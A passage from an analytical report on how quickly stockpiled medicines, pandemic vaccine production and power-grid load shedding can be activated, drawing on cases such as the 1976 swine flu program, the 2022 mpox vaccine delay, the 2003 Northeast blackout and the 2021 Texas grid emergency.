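| Central | Federal warehouses | None | Request, federal release, division among sites, opening the sites, use |
| Forward-deployed, federal | Warehouses near likely targets | None | The same, with a shorter drive |
| Forward-deployed, state | State depots | Request to Washington, federal release | State release, opening the sites, use |
| Cached | Hospitals, pharmacies, workplaces | Also dividing and shipping the supplies | Order to dispense, use |
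| Predispensed | Homes | Also opening dispensing sites | Public instruction, use |

Moving a federal warehouse closer to a city shortens the drive but removes none of the decisions needed to release the stock, while giving the stock to the state removes two. New York has its own depots that can get supplies to any part of the state within four hours, and it asks for federal help only if it has used or committed its own stock.

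Even the shorter drive may not get antibiotics to people any sooner. The limited data available to the committee suggested that local authorities need eight hours or more to open their dispensing sites, and the first push shipments would probably reach the highest-risk cities within four to eight hours of the decision. Antibiotics that arrived after two hours would wait at least six more for the sites to open. The committee thought that cutting transport time to less than eight hours was unlikely to be worth the money unless the sites could open faster. It cites studies suggesting that cities should expand their capacity to dispense before they add to their stocks.

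Under the CHEMPACK program, local responders can use nerve-agent antidotes stored in hospitals and fire stations without waiting for federal approval. The federal government keeps control of the drugs and replaces them when they expire, while the states guard them and distribute them after an attack. This arrangement suits nerve agents partly because victims fall ill so quickly. A paramedic with a dozen choking patients has good evidence of an attack and doesn't need federal confirmation.

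For the first four days of an anthrax attack, a pharmacist with a stock of doxycycline would see no symptoms in patients, and the only warning might be a laboratory result from an air filter across town. Storing the antibiotics locally removes shipping and some approvals, but someone still has to interpret that result, which was probably the longest part of the decision already.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Israel distributed the antidote atropine to all its citizens in case of a chemical attack, which is as far as a country can take this approach. The main decision left was whether to order people to use it. The authorities never gave that order, and Israel later dropped the program for budgetary reasons. The episode is evidence that a government can get an antidote into every home in advance, but it leaves open how quickly officials would have given the order and how many people would have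 injected themselves by mistake.

Putting drugs in homes also means choosing them before the attack, which is a drawback with anthrax. The Department of Homeland Security formally recognized strains resistant to several antibiotics as a threat in 2006. In a pilot program, postal workers kept kits at home that contained only doxycycline, whereas the central stockpile has several antibiotics. Every plan must start with a guess about which drug will work, because laboratory results come too late. Health workers at dispensing sites can correct the guess by handing out a different drug, if they have enough of it. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that a plan relying only on predispensed drugs cannot do this after an attack.

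It also raised the concern that an attacker could learn which drug the kits contain. A government can keep the contents of its warehouses secret, but it has to tell thousands of households what pills they are storing. An attacker who knew that every home had doxycycline would have a reason to look for a strain that resists it. If the attacker used such a strain, the city would need a second drug from the central stockpile and all the dispensing sites that the household kits were supposed to make unnecessary.

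## Starting vaccine production

Antibiotics for anthrax are already stockpiled because doctors know the disease. If an attacker released a new virus, there would be no vaccine against it to send. Officials would have factories, contracts and perhaps a similar vaccine that manufacturers could adapt, and producing doses would take months. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the time officials spent deciding mattered little compared with the time production took. Decision time mattered more in the 2022 mpox outbreak, because the United States already owned enough vaccine to protect millions of people, but most of it was still in bulk containers in Denmark when the outbreak began.

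### Seven decisions before the first injection

Officials and companies have to make at least seven decisions between the discovery of a new germ and the first injection. For influenza, the disease for which governments have planned most, they work roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | What they wait for | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an emergency | World Health Organization (WHO), national health ministers | Evidence that the disease is spreading and dangerous | Yes, unless a law or contract makes other steps wait for it |
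| Choose the strain | WHO, its laboratories, regulators | Virus samples, and a version that grows well in production | Funding and contracts can proceed meanwhile, bulk production can't |
| Commit money | Health ministries, legislatures | A forecast of how much vaccine people will need | Yes, at the risk of waste |
| Switch factories from seasonal vaccine | Manufacturers | A firm order | Preparations can start early |
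| Accept trial evidence | Regulators and their advisers | Results from volunteers | Production can run during the trials |
| Authorize use | Regulators, sometimes after a minister acts first | Trial results, proof that the factory is safe | Inspections can come early, the final approval can't |
| Begin vaccinating | Health ministries, local health departments | Finished doses, and evidence that people need them | Planning can start early |

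When decisions overlap, a slow one may not delay production. If finding the money takes three weeks and preparing a usable virus takes four, the money could arrive a week late without delaying it. In May 2009, HHS was preparing for full-scale production while still trying to understand the infection, according to Pink Sheet's *Vaccine For Swine Flu Faces Multiple Decision Points By Government* (2009).

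Starting production early can waste money. A factory that starts before the trials finish may have to throw its product away, and a government that orders early may end up with vaccine against an epidemic that never comes, as happened in 1976.

### The swine flu program of 1976

CDC found a swine flu virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus in samples sent to it on February 10, 1976. The samples came from sick recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and blood tests later showed that more than 200 recruits had caught the virus from one another. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is a first-hand account of what followed by David Sencer, then CDC's director, and Donald Millar, who ran the program. On March 10 the government's vaccine advisers recommended a mass campaign. On March 13 the health secretary received a memo proposing to buy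 enough vaccine for the whole population. President Gerald Ford agreed later that month.

Officials hurried partly because vaccine production would soon have stopped for several months. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, and they had just finished the vaccine for the coming winter. They would normally have slaughtered the roosters next, leaving them without fertilized eggs. Officials therefore had to decide about manufacturing in March, but the decision about vaccinating people could wait until the vaccine was available in the autumn.

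Ford's announcement committed the government both to making the vaccine and to immunizing everyone. One adviser had wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it, but the group never worked out what evidence would lead them to only stockpile it. Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the program with the political scientist Richard Neustadt, compared making the vaccine to buying insurance. He told WNYC Studios that the government had failed to separate that step from the decision to immunize everyone.

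The threshold formula for uncertain alarms supports him. The whole program had a budget of $137 million. Even if the chance of a pandemic was only 1 percent, spending all of it was justified as long as the vaccine would avert a loss of more than about $13.6 billion, and a repeat of 1918 would have cost far more than that. The memo made much the same argument, that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness." But vaccinating healthy people can also cause side effects and damage public trust. And by October a pandemic was less likely than in March, because more than seven months had passed without any sign of the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix.

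The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, but most epidemiologists concluded that there were more cases than usual. A 1977 opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson put the number at several hundred. The risk of dying from it was around one in two million, which implies about 20 deaths. Officials suspended the program on December 16, and the pandemic never came. Sencer and Millar argue that the vaccine's benefit would have far exceeded this risk if swine flu had been spreading. This is probably true, and it is also a good reason to wait for signs of spread before vaccinating people.

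Waiting is also dangerous, and Sencer and Millar base their defense of the program on that danger. Officials feared that once the virus was spreading, it would spread faster than any campaign could vaccinate people. At 4.5 million people a week, vaccinating all of the roughly 218 million Americans would have taken 48 weeks. A stockpile would therefore have protected only part of the population in time, unless health workers could have gone much faster. But Sencer and Millar note that in 1918 several months passed between the first outbreak at an army camp in the spring and the widespread outbreaks of late summer. With a similar gap, a campaign that started from a full stockpile would have had a useful lead, though an attacker who released a virus in a dozen cities at once would not leave such a gap.

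The program was also delayed by a question of legal liability that an official had dismissed earlier. In January 1976, before the outbreak, CDC had proposed a law to compensate people harmed by recommended vaccines. Somebody in the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with a handwritten note saying that this was not a problem. Later that year, when the vaccine was ready for bottling, the manufacturers refused to release it unless the government protected them against lawsuits. The government quickly agreed, but the demand gave the public the impression that something was wrong with the vaccine. Congress could have settled the liability rule years earlier, because it doesn't depend on which virus is spreading.

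### The pandemic declaration of 2009

In 2009 the decision to produce vaccine was separate from the decision to use it, as Fineberg had wanted. That July, HHS committed $884 million to the main ingredients for a vaccine against a new H1N1 flu. Its statement, reprinted in Disabled World's *H1N1 Vaccine Ingredients Purchased by HHS*, described them as useful for a future immunization program "if a program is recommended." The vaccine still came late. The first Americans received it on October 5, and the autumn wave of infections peaked later that month, when most people who wanted a dose couldn't get one.

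Waiting for WHO to declare a pandemic may have delayed vaccine production in 2009. WHO then used a six-phase scale, in which phase 6 was a pandemic, and some governments had contracts that required manufacturers to switch to pandemic vaccine when a pandemic began. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes how WHO's declaration, together with CDC's recommendation, set off a race among the few companies able to make the vaccine. WHO had moved to phase 4 on April 27, soon after laboratories identified the virus, but it didn't declare phase 6 until June 11. A government that could not act until phase 6 would have waited 45 days after phase 4.

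For most of those days, the companies could not have started bulk production anyway, because they did not yet have a seed virus. Laboratories have to prepare this version of the flu virus, which is safe to handle and grows in eggs, before companies can make vaccine in bulk. The first seed viruses reached manufacturers in late May, so waiting for the declaration could have delayed production by about two weeks.

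The United States didn't wait for phase 6. KFF's *U.S. Releases $1B For H1N1 Vaccine Testing, Production* reported that the country released $1 billion for testing and production in May, while WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, was still defending her choice to hold off on declaring phase 6. EMA, the European Union's medicines agency, also started early and began preparing at phase 4 to authorize pandemic vaccines.

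The virus itself caused more delay, because it grew poorly in eggs. A current British contract shows how poor growth turns into lost time. Under the UK Health Security Agency's *Agreement for the reservation of manufacturing capacity* (2023), the manufacturer Seqirus has to deliver each week

weekly supply = reserved capacity × (actual yield ÷ assumed yield)

If the virus grows half as well as the parties assumed, each week brings half as many doses, and a ten-week order takes twenty weeks. The last people in line then wait ten weeks longer, five times the two weeks that a government might have lost to the declaration. The halving is only an illustration, but even a yield 20 percent below the assumption would add two and a half weeks to the order.

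The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, blamed planning instead. It argued that recombinant vaccine, which manufacturers make without growing the flu virus, could have provided perhaps tens of millions of doses by the time of the shortage if the government had paid for it in time. The argument has some merit, since choosing a slow technology was also a human decision. But US regulators didn't license a recombinant flu vaccine until 2013, so using one in 2009 would have meant giving millions of people an unlicensed product during a pandemic that turned out to be fairly mild.

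In May, nobody knew how mild the disease would be. By the end of the month, WHO had counted 12,954 confirmed cases and 92 deaths, according to KFF, a death rate of 0.7 percent. That rate was too high because most people with mild infections had never been tested, and later estimates put the death rate among infected Americans at about 0.02 percent. Reliable evidence of severity took months to arrive, and an official who acted on the early figures would have overestimated the danger more than thirtyfold.

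### Vaccine in the wrong container

When the first American case of mpox appeared in mid-May 2022, the United States didn't need to find a new vaccine or test one. The FDA had already licensed Jynneos, made by the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, against both smallpox and mpox. The country had once held some 20 million doses, according to WRAL's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine This Year*, but had let them expire without replacing them. What remained was mostly in Denmark, and each part of it was waiting for someone to do something:

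| Supply | What it waited for |
|---|---|
| 372,000 finished doses | A request to ship them, which for most of the doses came weeks after the first case |
| About 786,000 finished doses | An FDA inspection of the plant that filled the vials |
| Bulk vaccine equal to about 16.5 million doses | An order to put it into vials, and a free filling line |

Bavarian Nordic had opened a new filling plant and planned to submit its paperwork in August for an inspection in the fall. After mpox began spreading in Europe, the company and the FDA brought the inspection forward. The FDA had completed the inspection by July 13, and a spokeswoman said she expected no delay in supply, The Columbian reported. The agency cleared the doses on July 27, according to Perrone (2022). That was about ten weeks after the first American case.

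Such inspections are important because a contaminated filling line could harm many people. But inspectors assess the plant itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether there is an outbreak. If the FDA had inspected the plant when it opened, the 786,000 doses could have left Denmark in May or June without additional risk.

The bulk vaccine was delayed for a different reason. HHS was slow to ask for it in vials, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Could Have Had Many More Doses of Monkeypox Vaccine* (2022), and by the time it placed its orders, Bavarian Nordic had booked other customers and couldn't do the work for months. The delay in deciding therefore caused a longer delay in manufacturing. Dividing response time into decision and delivery would count those months as a manufacturing delay, even though the late decision caused them.

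In August HHS (2022) announced a way to avoid the queue for some of the 5.5 million vials it had ordered from the bulk stock. A Michigan company would set up the first American line for filling them and would fill 2.5 million (American Hospital Association, 2022). At the time of the announcement, the United States had more than 14,000 cases, and HHS had distributed almost a million doses.

The fastest increase in supply came from a regulatory decision. On August 9, the FDA allowed health workers to inject the vaccine into the skin instead of under it, which takes a fifth as much (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA issues Jynneos EUA to stretch monkeypox vaccine supply*). A vial that had provided one dose could now provide up to five. The FDA first needed the health secretary to formally determine that an emergency authorization was justified, and it acted immediately after he did.

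### What activates a standby contract

The British agreement with Seqirus is a stored defense in the form of a contract. The government pays an annual fee, and in return Seqirus stockpiles materials and keeps capacity ready for pandemic flu vaccine. The contract runs for four years from September 2023 unless the parties change that. The government has no obligation to order anything, and it normally can't place an order until there is a "Declaration of a Pandemic." WHO can bring this about by publicly classifying the spread of a flu virus as a pandemic, but the contract provides two other ways:

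- WHO or national reference laboratories verify that the same virus is causing sustained outbreaks in communities in at least two countries in different WHO regions, and its severity reaches a set level.
- WHO recommends that manufacturers switch to pandemic vaccine and names the strain.

Any one of these conditions is enough to start production, so a hesitant WHO director-general couldn't block it alone. The severity condition refers to category 2 of a CDC scale, and that category begins at one death per thousand cases. The raw figures from May 2009 would have easily met this condition, but the later estimates would have fallen well short.

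Britain can also order earlier, for example once WHO declares an ordinary international health emergency over a flu virus, but it then gets much weaker promises. The guaranteed delivery dates don't apply, and Seqirus will stop making seasonal vaccine only after it has a firm order and both sides have agreed on the risks and on compensation. The license for the pandemic version also assumes that WHO has declared a pandemic, so the parties would first have to agree on another route to approval. Reaching these agreements could easily take weeks, even though Seqirus must meet officials within two business days if they ask.

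Some of the delay in the contract is harmless, because Seqirus has to start preparing its factories immediately after a declaration, whether or not Britain has ordered. The government's deadline for ordering depends on whichever comes later, the declaration or the arrival of the seed virus, and the government can change or cancel its order until that deadline. This gives officials time to decide while the laboratories work. If the contract itself needs changing during a pandemic, each step has a deadline one-fifth as long as usual. A change that Britain requests would take up to seven business days to assess, approve and sign, instead of the normal 35.

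A deliberate attack would expose gaps in this arrangement. The contract covers only influenza, so an engineered coronavirus wouldn't activate it. It also doesn't specify what happens if a second flu strain reaches the later alert stages during a pandemic, so the two sides would have to discuss what to do. Finally, it lists terrorism among the events beyond a party's control that can excuse a failure to perform. If an attacker released a virus and then sabotaged the factory, Britain could be left without vaccine despite having placed a valid order.

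WHO's categories have changed since Britain signed the contract. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares health emergencies, took effect in September 2025 and added a higher level called a pandemic emergency. WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease is spreading widely between and within countries and overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten serious social and economic disruption and require coordinated international action. Since a high risk is enough, the declaration could come earlier than phase 6 did in 2009. It would probably activate the British contract, whose definition of a pandemic allows for other categories WHO may adopt. But a company reluctant to switch could dispute the wording, so it would be easier to settle the point now.

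The United States rejected these amendments in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026, so it relies on its own declarations and contracts. It has also given up some of its fastest options. In May 2025 HHS canceled an award of about $590 million to Moderna to develop vaccines against H5N1 bird flu and other potential pandemic strains. That August it began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Companies make these vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus. In 2020 Moderna injected its first trial volunteer about nine weeks after scientists published the sequence of the COVID-19 virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect too poorly against respiratory infections, which many vaccine researchers dispute. The cuts would leave the government more dependent on seed viruses and eggs if a new flu virus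 emerged.

HHS seems to have learned from mpox in its handling of H5N1. In 2024 it paid to put about 4.8 million doses of its bulk bird flu vaccine into vials, before the virus had shown sustained spread between people.

### How many days the decisions take

The three cases give a rough idea of how much of the total time was due to people deciding:

| Case | Start and end | Total | Time for decisions |
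|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Virus identified in February, first injections in early October | About 240 days | At most 50 days until the president agreed, plus the dispute over lawsuits |
| H1N1, 2009 | WHO's phase 4, first American injections | 161 days | Little or none in the United States, perhaps 14 days for countries that waited for phase 6 |
| Mpox, 2022 | First American case, release of the 786,000 doses | About 70 days | Nearly all |

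The 50 days in 1976 overstate the time spent on decisions, because laboratories were investigating the virus for much of that period. Removing all 50 would have made the response only about 1.26 times as fast. For a new virus and an egg-based vaccine, two to seven weeks is a reasonable estimate for the decisions, compared with five months or more for biology, testing and manufacture. When the vaccine already exists, decisions can take up nearly all of the response time.

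Slow decisions can do great harm even when they account for a small share of the total delay, since infections that double every three days grow about 25-fold in two weeks. Committee decisions are also usually easier to speed up than egg-based vaccine production.

Developing vaccines faster would make this more pressing. The FDA took 21 days to authorize Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine after the company applied in November 2020, about 6 percent of the time from the publication of the virus's sequence to the first American injection outside a trial. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days. A 21-day review would take up a fifth of that time.

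Regulators could shorten the review by checking data as it arrives, and a longer review wouldn't necessarily make the vaccine safer. Sencer and Millar point out that very rare side effects can be detected only after many people have been vaccinated. The nerve disorder of 1976 affected roughly one vaccinated person in 100,000, so a trial with several thousand volunteers would most likely have missed it, however long regulators studied the data. Officials would have learned more by vaccinating the people at highest risk first and monitoring them closely than by deliberating for another month, and the vaccine would have protected those people in the meantime.

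## Disconnecting parts of the power grid

The operators of a failing power grid may have minutes to act, or no time at all, whereas American officials had weeks to argue about the swine flu vaccine in 1976. The operators' main defense is to disconnect part of the grid, such as a damaged line, a block of customers or a whole region, to save the rest. Engineers automated the fastest of these decisions decades ago, so the grid is a good test of the premise that activating a stored defense needs human judgment.

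### Why a grid must hold its frequency and voltage

A grid can store only a little of the electricity it carries, so power plants have to produce about as much as customers are using at any moment. The current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 times in Europe, and the large generators turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus makes it rise. Large deviations from the normal frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, so plants disconnect themselves before that happens. During a power shortage, each plant that disconnects makes the shortage worse.

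Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. It depends on reactive power, the energy that builds up magnetic and electric fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power can't travel far over heavily loaded lines, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), so a city can have enough electricity but lack the local equipment to hold up its voltage. Very low voltage can lead to a collapse, and very high voltage can make current arc across insulation. A normal frequency doesn't show that every city is safe, because frequency is normally almost the same throughout a connected grid, while voltage differs from place to place.

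A local fault spreads because electricity flows along every available path, and operators have few ways to steer it. When a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. They heat up and sag, and if one touches a tree, the short circuit disconnects that line too. North American rules therefore require operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. That gives them plenty of time to decide what to do, unless another line fails first.

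### Five ways to disconnect, from fastest to slowest

| Response | Usual time | What it depends on | Who or what acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Fractions of a second | Current and voltage on one line or machine | The relay and a circuit breaker | It disconnects a line that has no fault |
| Automatic load shedding | Seconds | Frequency or local voltage | Relays at substations | It comes too late or drops too little |
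| Operator-ordered load shedding | Minutes | Reserves, frequency, loading of lines | Control room staff | Staff don't see the danger in time |
| Planned islands | Seconds if automatic, longer if operators prepare them | Power flows between regions | Relays or control rooms | An island has too little generation |
| Government emergency order | Hours or days | Intelligence, reports from operators | In the United States, the president and the energy secretary | The grid has already collapsed |

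The most common relay on a transmission line divides the voltage by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops and the relay opens the circuit breakers. This can take less than a tenth of a second. After a longer delay, relays also respond to faults beyond the end of their own line, in case the relay there fails.

Load shedding means cutting off some customers so that the others keep their power. In the automatic version, relays disconnect blocks of customers when the grid's frequency or voltage falls to a set limit. In much of North America, relays disconnect the first block at 59.3 hertz and more blocks if the frequency keeps falling. They disconnect the last block just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which power plants' own protection would start to disconnect the plants. Some utilities also have relays that shed load when local voltage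 falls to around 90 percent of normal for several seconds. Engineers still have to use judgment, but they do so beforehand, when they choose the blocks and the limits. Setting limits in advance works well for frequency because frequency directly measures the shortage of power, and few other defenses have such a good measure.

An island is a part of the grid that runs on its own. It keeps running only if its power plants can supply its customers. In the 2003 blackout, most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces became an island. New England had been exporting nearly 600 megawatts, so the island had enough generation and mostly kept its power. The island around New York City had been importing power and blacked out, even though relays cut off more than 40 percent of the load of Consolidated Edison, the city's utility.

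The grid split into those islands at its weakest lines, without a plan or any action by operators. The Task Force also considered whether a region could have saved itself by deliberately separating before the disturbance reached it. It advised against this because the separation could itself have destabilized the grid and because nothing that day would have triggered it in time. This is good evidence against separating in the middle of a fast cascade. Operators with an hour's warning would be better placed, since they could start plants or shed load until the future island's supply matched its demand.

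### An hour around Cleveland

The 2003 blackout began in the area of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force reconstructed the afternoon of August 14 as follows:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails, and the operators don't notice |
| 15:05 | A first major transmission line fails |
| 15:32 | A second line fails after touching a tree |
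| 15:41 | A third line fails |
| 15:45 | A shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line, Sammis-Star, disconnects and the cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 500 generating units have shut down, in an area where about 50 million people live |

Investigators calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected could have prevented the blackout. The fourth line disconnected 61 minutes after the first line failed, but for about 40 of those minutes the operators did not know that anything was wrong on their own system. Other control rooms and power plants phoned them repeatedly. Because their screens showed no trouble, the operators concluded that the problem was somewhere else.

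That left about 20 minutes. The operators never ordered any load shedding, and it isn't clear that they could have done it in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few of its customers remotely, and its load-shedding plan relied largely on calling out staff to do the switching. The operators also needed to shed more load as more lines failed. Detecting the problem took most of the hour, and shedding the load might well have taken longer than the time left, even if someone had decided to do it at 15:45.

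One delay that afternoon did come from people checking a request. At 15:35 a neighboring utility asked for a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve the third line. Such cuts are usually 25 to 50 MW, and the line failed while operators were trying to find out why this one was so large. The check did no harm, because such cuts normally take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and investigators found that this one would barely have reduced the overload.

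Fairly weak evidence would have justified deliberately blacking out part of Cleveland. The cascade cut off 61,800 MW of demand. If each megawatt lost is equally bad and the outages last equally long, shedding 1,500 MW is worthwhile once the probability of a cascade exceeds 1,500/61,800, or about 2.4 percent. An operator might still hesitate, because customers would notice the outage but not the cascade it prevented. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines.

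Relays that respond to low voltage might have disconnected enough load automatically, but FirstEnergy had none. Relays that respond to low frequency didn't help before the cascade because the problem was overloaded lines and low voltage around Cleveland. Once the grid broke apart and the frequency fell, they disconnected roughly 25,000 MW across the region. This didn't prevent the blackout, although it was about 17 times what would have been enough a few minutes earlier.

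### Forty minutes in Texas

In February 2021 a severe cold spell froze equipment at Texas power plants while people were turning up their heating. ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, could import at most 1,220 MW from outside. The timeline for the night of February 15 comes from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards, except for the last two orders, which come from Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021).

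| Time | Frequency in hertz | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | 59.958 | ERCOT declares the first level of emergency because reserves are low |
| 1:18 | 59.932 | Reserves fall below the limit for the highest level |
| 1:20 | 59.944 | ERCOT orders 1,000 MW of load shedding |
| 1:26 | 60.001 | The frequency recovers briefly |
| 1:45 | 59.820 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW |
| 1:50 | About 59.5 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW |
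| 1:51 | Below 59.4 | Nine-minute timers start at many power plants |
| 1:54 | 59.304 | The frequency reaches its lowest point |
| 1:55 | About 59.3 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Above 59.7 | ERCOT orders a final 2,000 MW |

The Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid might have lost power. If ERCOT had needed a five-minute phone call to get approval for each order, the calls could have used up the remaining 4 minutes and 37 seconds.

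ERCOT's operators ordered the first load shedding two minutes after reserves crossed the limit. They could act that quickly because written procedures told them what to do at each level of reserves, and they already had the authority to do it. This was a form of advance authorization, which is permission given before an emergency to act within stated limits without further approval. People still made the decisions and could order larger cuts as power plants failed, but they didn't have to work out in the middle of the night whether they were allowed to.

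Automatic load shedding never started, because the frequency stopped falling 0.004 hertz above the first limit of 59.3 hertz. Between 59.3 and 59.4 hertz, the timers at the power plants were running, but the relays that could have relieved the shortage did not act. If the frequency had fallen slightly further, the relays might have saved the grid by themselves. Instead, the operators had to act in the gap between these two automatic rules, which engineers had set for other purposes.

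To save the grid, ERCOT kept ordering outages for nearly three days, with 20,000 MW disconnected at the worst point. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the cold spell, some for four days. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC connect most of the deaths to power outages. Ice had also brought down power lines, so load shedding didn't cause all of this harm. But disconnecting customers can do much more harm in freezing weather than on a summer afternoon in Ohio.

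Utilities had meant to rotate the outages so that nobody would be without power for long. This was difficult because they couldn't cut off hospitals and other critical customers. They also had to keep at least 25 percent of the load connected to the automatic relays, which can only shed customers who still have power. Some utilities used those circuits for the ordered outages anyway, which left less load for the relays to drop in a second emergency.

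The outages also reduced the power plants' fuel supply. Many Texas plants burn natural gas, and the wells and processing sites that supply them need electricity. Most of the gas facilities the inquiry surveyed weren't on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so some lost power. Nobody knows how much this worsened the shortage, because the cold was also shutting down gas sites. Utilities could have corrected the lists before the storm.

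### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On April 28, 2025, Spain lost its entire national load of 25,638 MW and Portugal its entire 5,900 MW within about 90 seconds of the first power plants disconnecting, according to Digital Substation. No control room could have diagnosed the problem and ordered a remedy in that time.

People had made important decisions in the half hour before the collapse. Shortly after noon, power twice began to swing back and forth between parts of the European grid. Operators reduced Spain's exports to France, brought lines back into service, and changed the settings of a direct-current link between the two countries. The swings died down, but these steps also tended to raise the voltage in Spain. At 12:32 generators began to disconnect, the voltage rose further, and more generators disconnected. By 12:33 the Iberian grid had separated from the rest of Europe and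 collapsed.

ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the final report of a panel of 49 experts on the 2025 Iberian blackout. The panel attributes the blackout to a combination of causes, including power swings, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid disconnection of generators in Spain. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the panel called the inability to control excessive voltage a key factor. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) also mentions delayed responses. Faster responses could have helped before 12:32, but after that only equipment that was already connected and adjusting the voltage automatically could have acted in time.

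Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but failed. It was badly suited to excessive voltage, because disconnecting customers leaves lines lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage further. A defense that acts quickly enough can still be useless or harmful if it was designed for a different kind of emergency.

### How automatic disconnection spreads a failure

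The relay that started the 2003 cascade worked as designed. The Sammis-Star line was carrying about 120 percent of its rated load at low voltage, which produced the same low ratio of voltage to current as a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line even though it had no short circuit. The line's power moved to other lines, where other relays did the same. The Task Force found that backup relays of this kind sped up the cascade and left operators less time to notice it.

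Many power plants also disconnected too early. Some were set to shut down in conditions that didn't endanger them, and others shut down before load shedding could restore the balance. Engineers have to choose settings tight enough to protect an expensive turbine but loose enough to keep it running when the grid most depends on it. The plant's owner pays for a broken turbine, while the public bears most of the cost of a blackout, so owners presumably have a reason to prefer tight settings.

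New Brunswick had a protection scheme for the loss of its link with New England. During the cascade, a power surge triggered the scheme even though the link was still intact. The mistake was understandable, since nobody can test such a scheme against every disturbance that might resemble the one it is for. An intruder could exploit the same weakness by falsifying a measurement, causing a correctly built device to do the wrong thing.

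The relays are still needed because short circuits can wreck equipment long before a person could respond. During the 2003 cascade, a supervisor had nothing useful to approve. Human oversight therefore has to come before an emergency, when engineers can check the settings of many owners' devices against one another.

### Isolating equipment on a suspicion

A falling frequency is a sign of trouble whatever its cause, but an intruder can spend months in a utility's computers without affecting any electrical measurement. To act before the intruder does, operators have to rely on evidence such as an unexplained login, which may be an employee working from home.

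The right decision depends a great deal on what operators disconnect. They can cut the control computers off from outside networks and run the substations by hand, which leaves customers with power. Or they can disconnect a power plant or a region from the grid, which may cause the outage they fear. Isolating the computers does much less harm if the alarm is false, so much weaker evidence justifies it. But a utility without remote control has to send people to switch off customers, much as FirstEnergy would have had to do in 2003, and it would struggle if a storm arrived the same day.

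On December 23, 2015, intruders used the control systems of three Ukrainian power distribution companies to open circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Automatic protection couldn't help because a breaker opened by an intruder is electrically the same as one opened by an operator. Cutting off customers also raises the frequency slightly, so it doesn't trigger relays that respond to low frequency. After the outage began, the companies switched to manual operation, and crews drove to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, but the companies had limited automation for much longer.

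The quick recovery depended on crews who knew how to run the substations without computers. The intruders had been in the networks for months before the attack, so the defenders would have had ample time to isolate the control systems if they had known about the intrusion. As in Ohio, nearly all of that time passed before the defenders knew they had a decision to make.

CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to computer attacks, describes a purely destructive attack on December 29, 2025, in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The attack took place in cold, snowy weather and targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the supply of electricity and heat continued, and that the attack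 on the wind and solar farms disrupted only communications. At the heat and power plant, the destructive program was blocked by standing protection, in the form of security software that was already running.

With communications down, grid operators couldn't remotely control wind and solar farms that were still producing power. Suppose they had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the intruders would switch the farms off. Disconnecting the farms first would have turned a 10 percent risk of losing their power into a certainty. That would have made sense only if a sudden loss was more than ten times as harmful as a planned one, or if the intruders could have done something worse than switch the farms off, such as damage the machines. The farms stayed connected, which was probably the right choice under these assumptions.

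The operators could make that choice without knowing who the attackers were. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. But the operators did need to know which sites the attackers had reached, and this took much longer to establish. In August 2026, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a second heat and power plant. An official who waited to learn the full extent of the attack before isolating anything would have acted well after it was over.

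### Emergency orders from Washington

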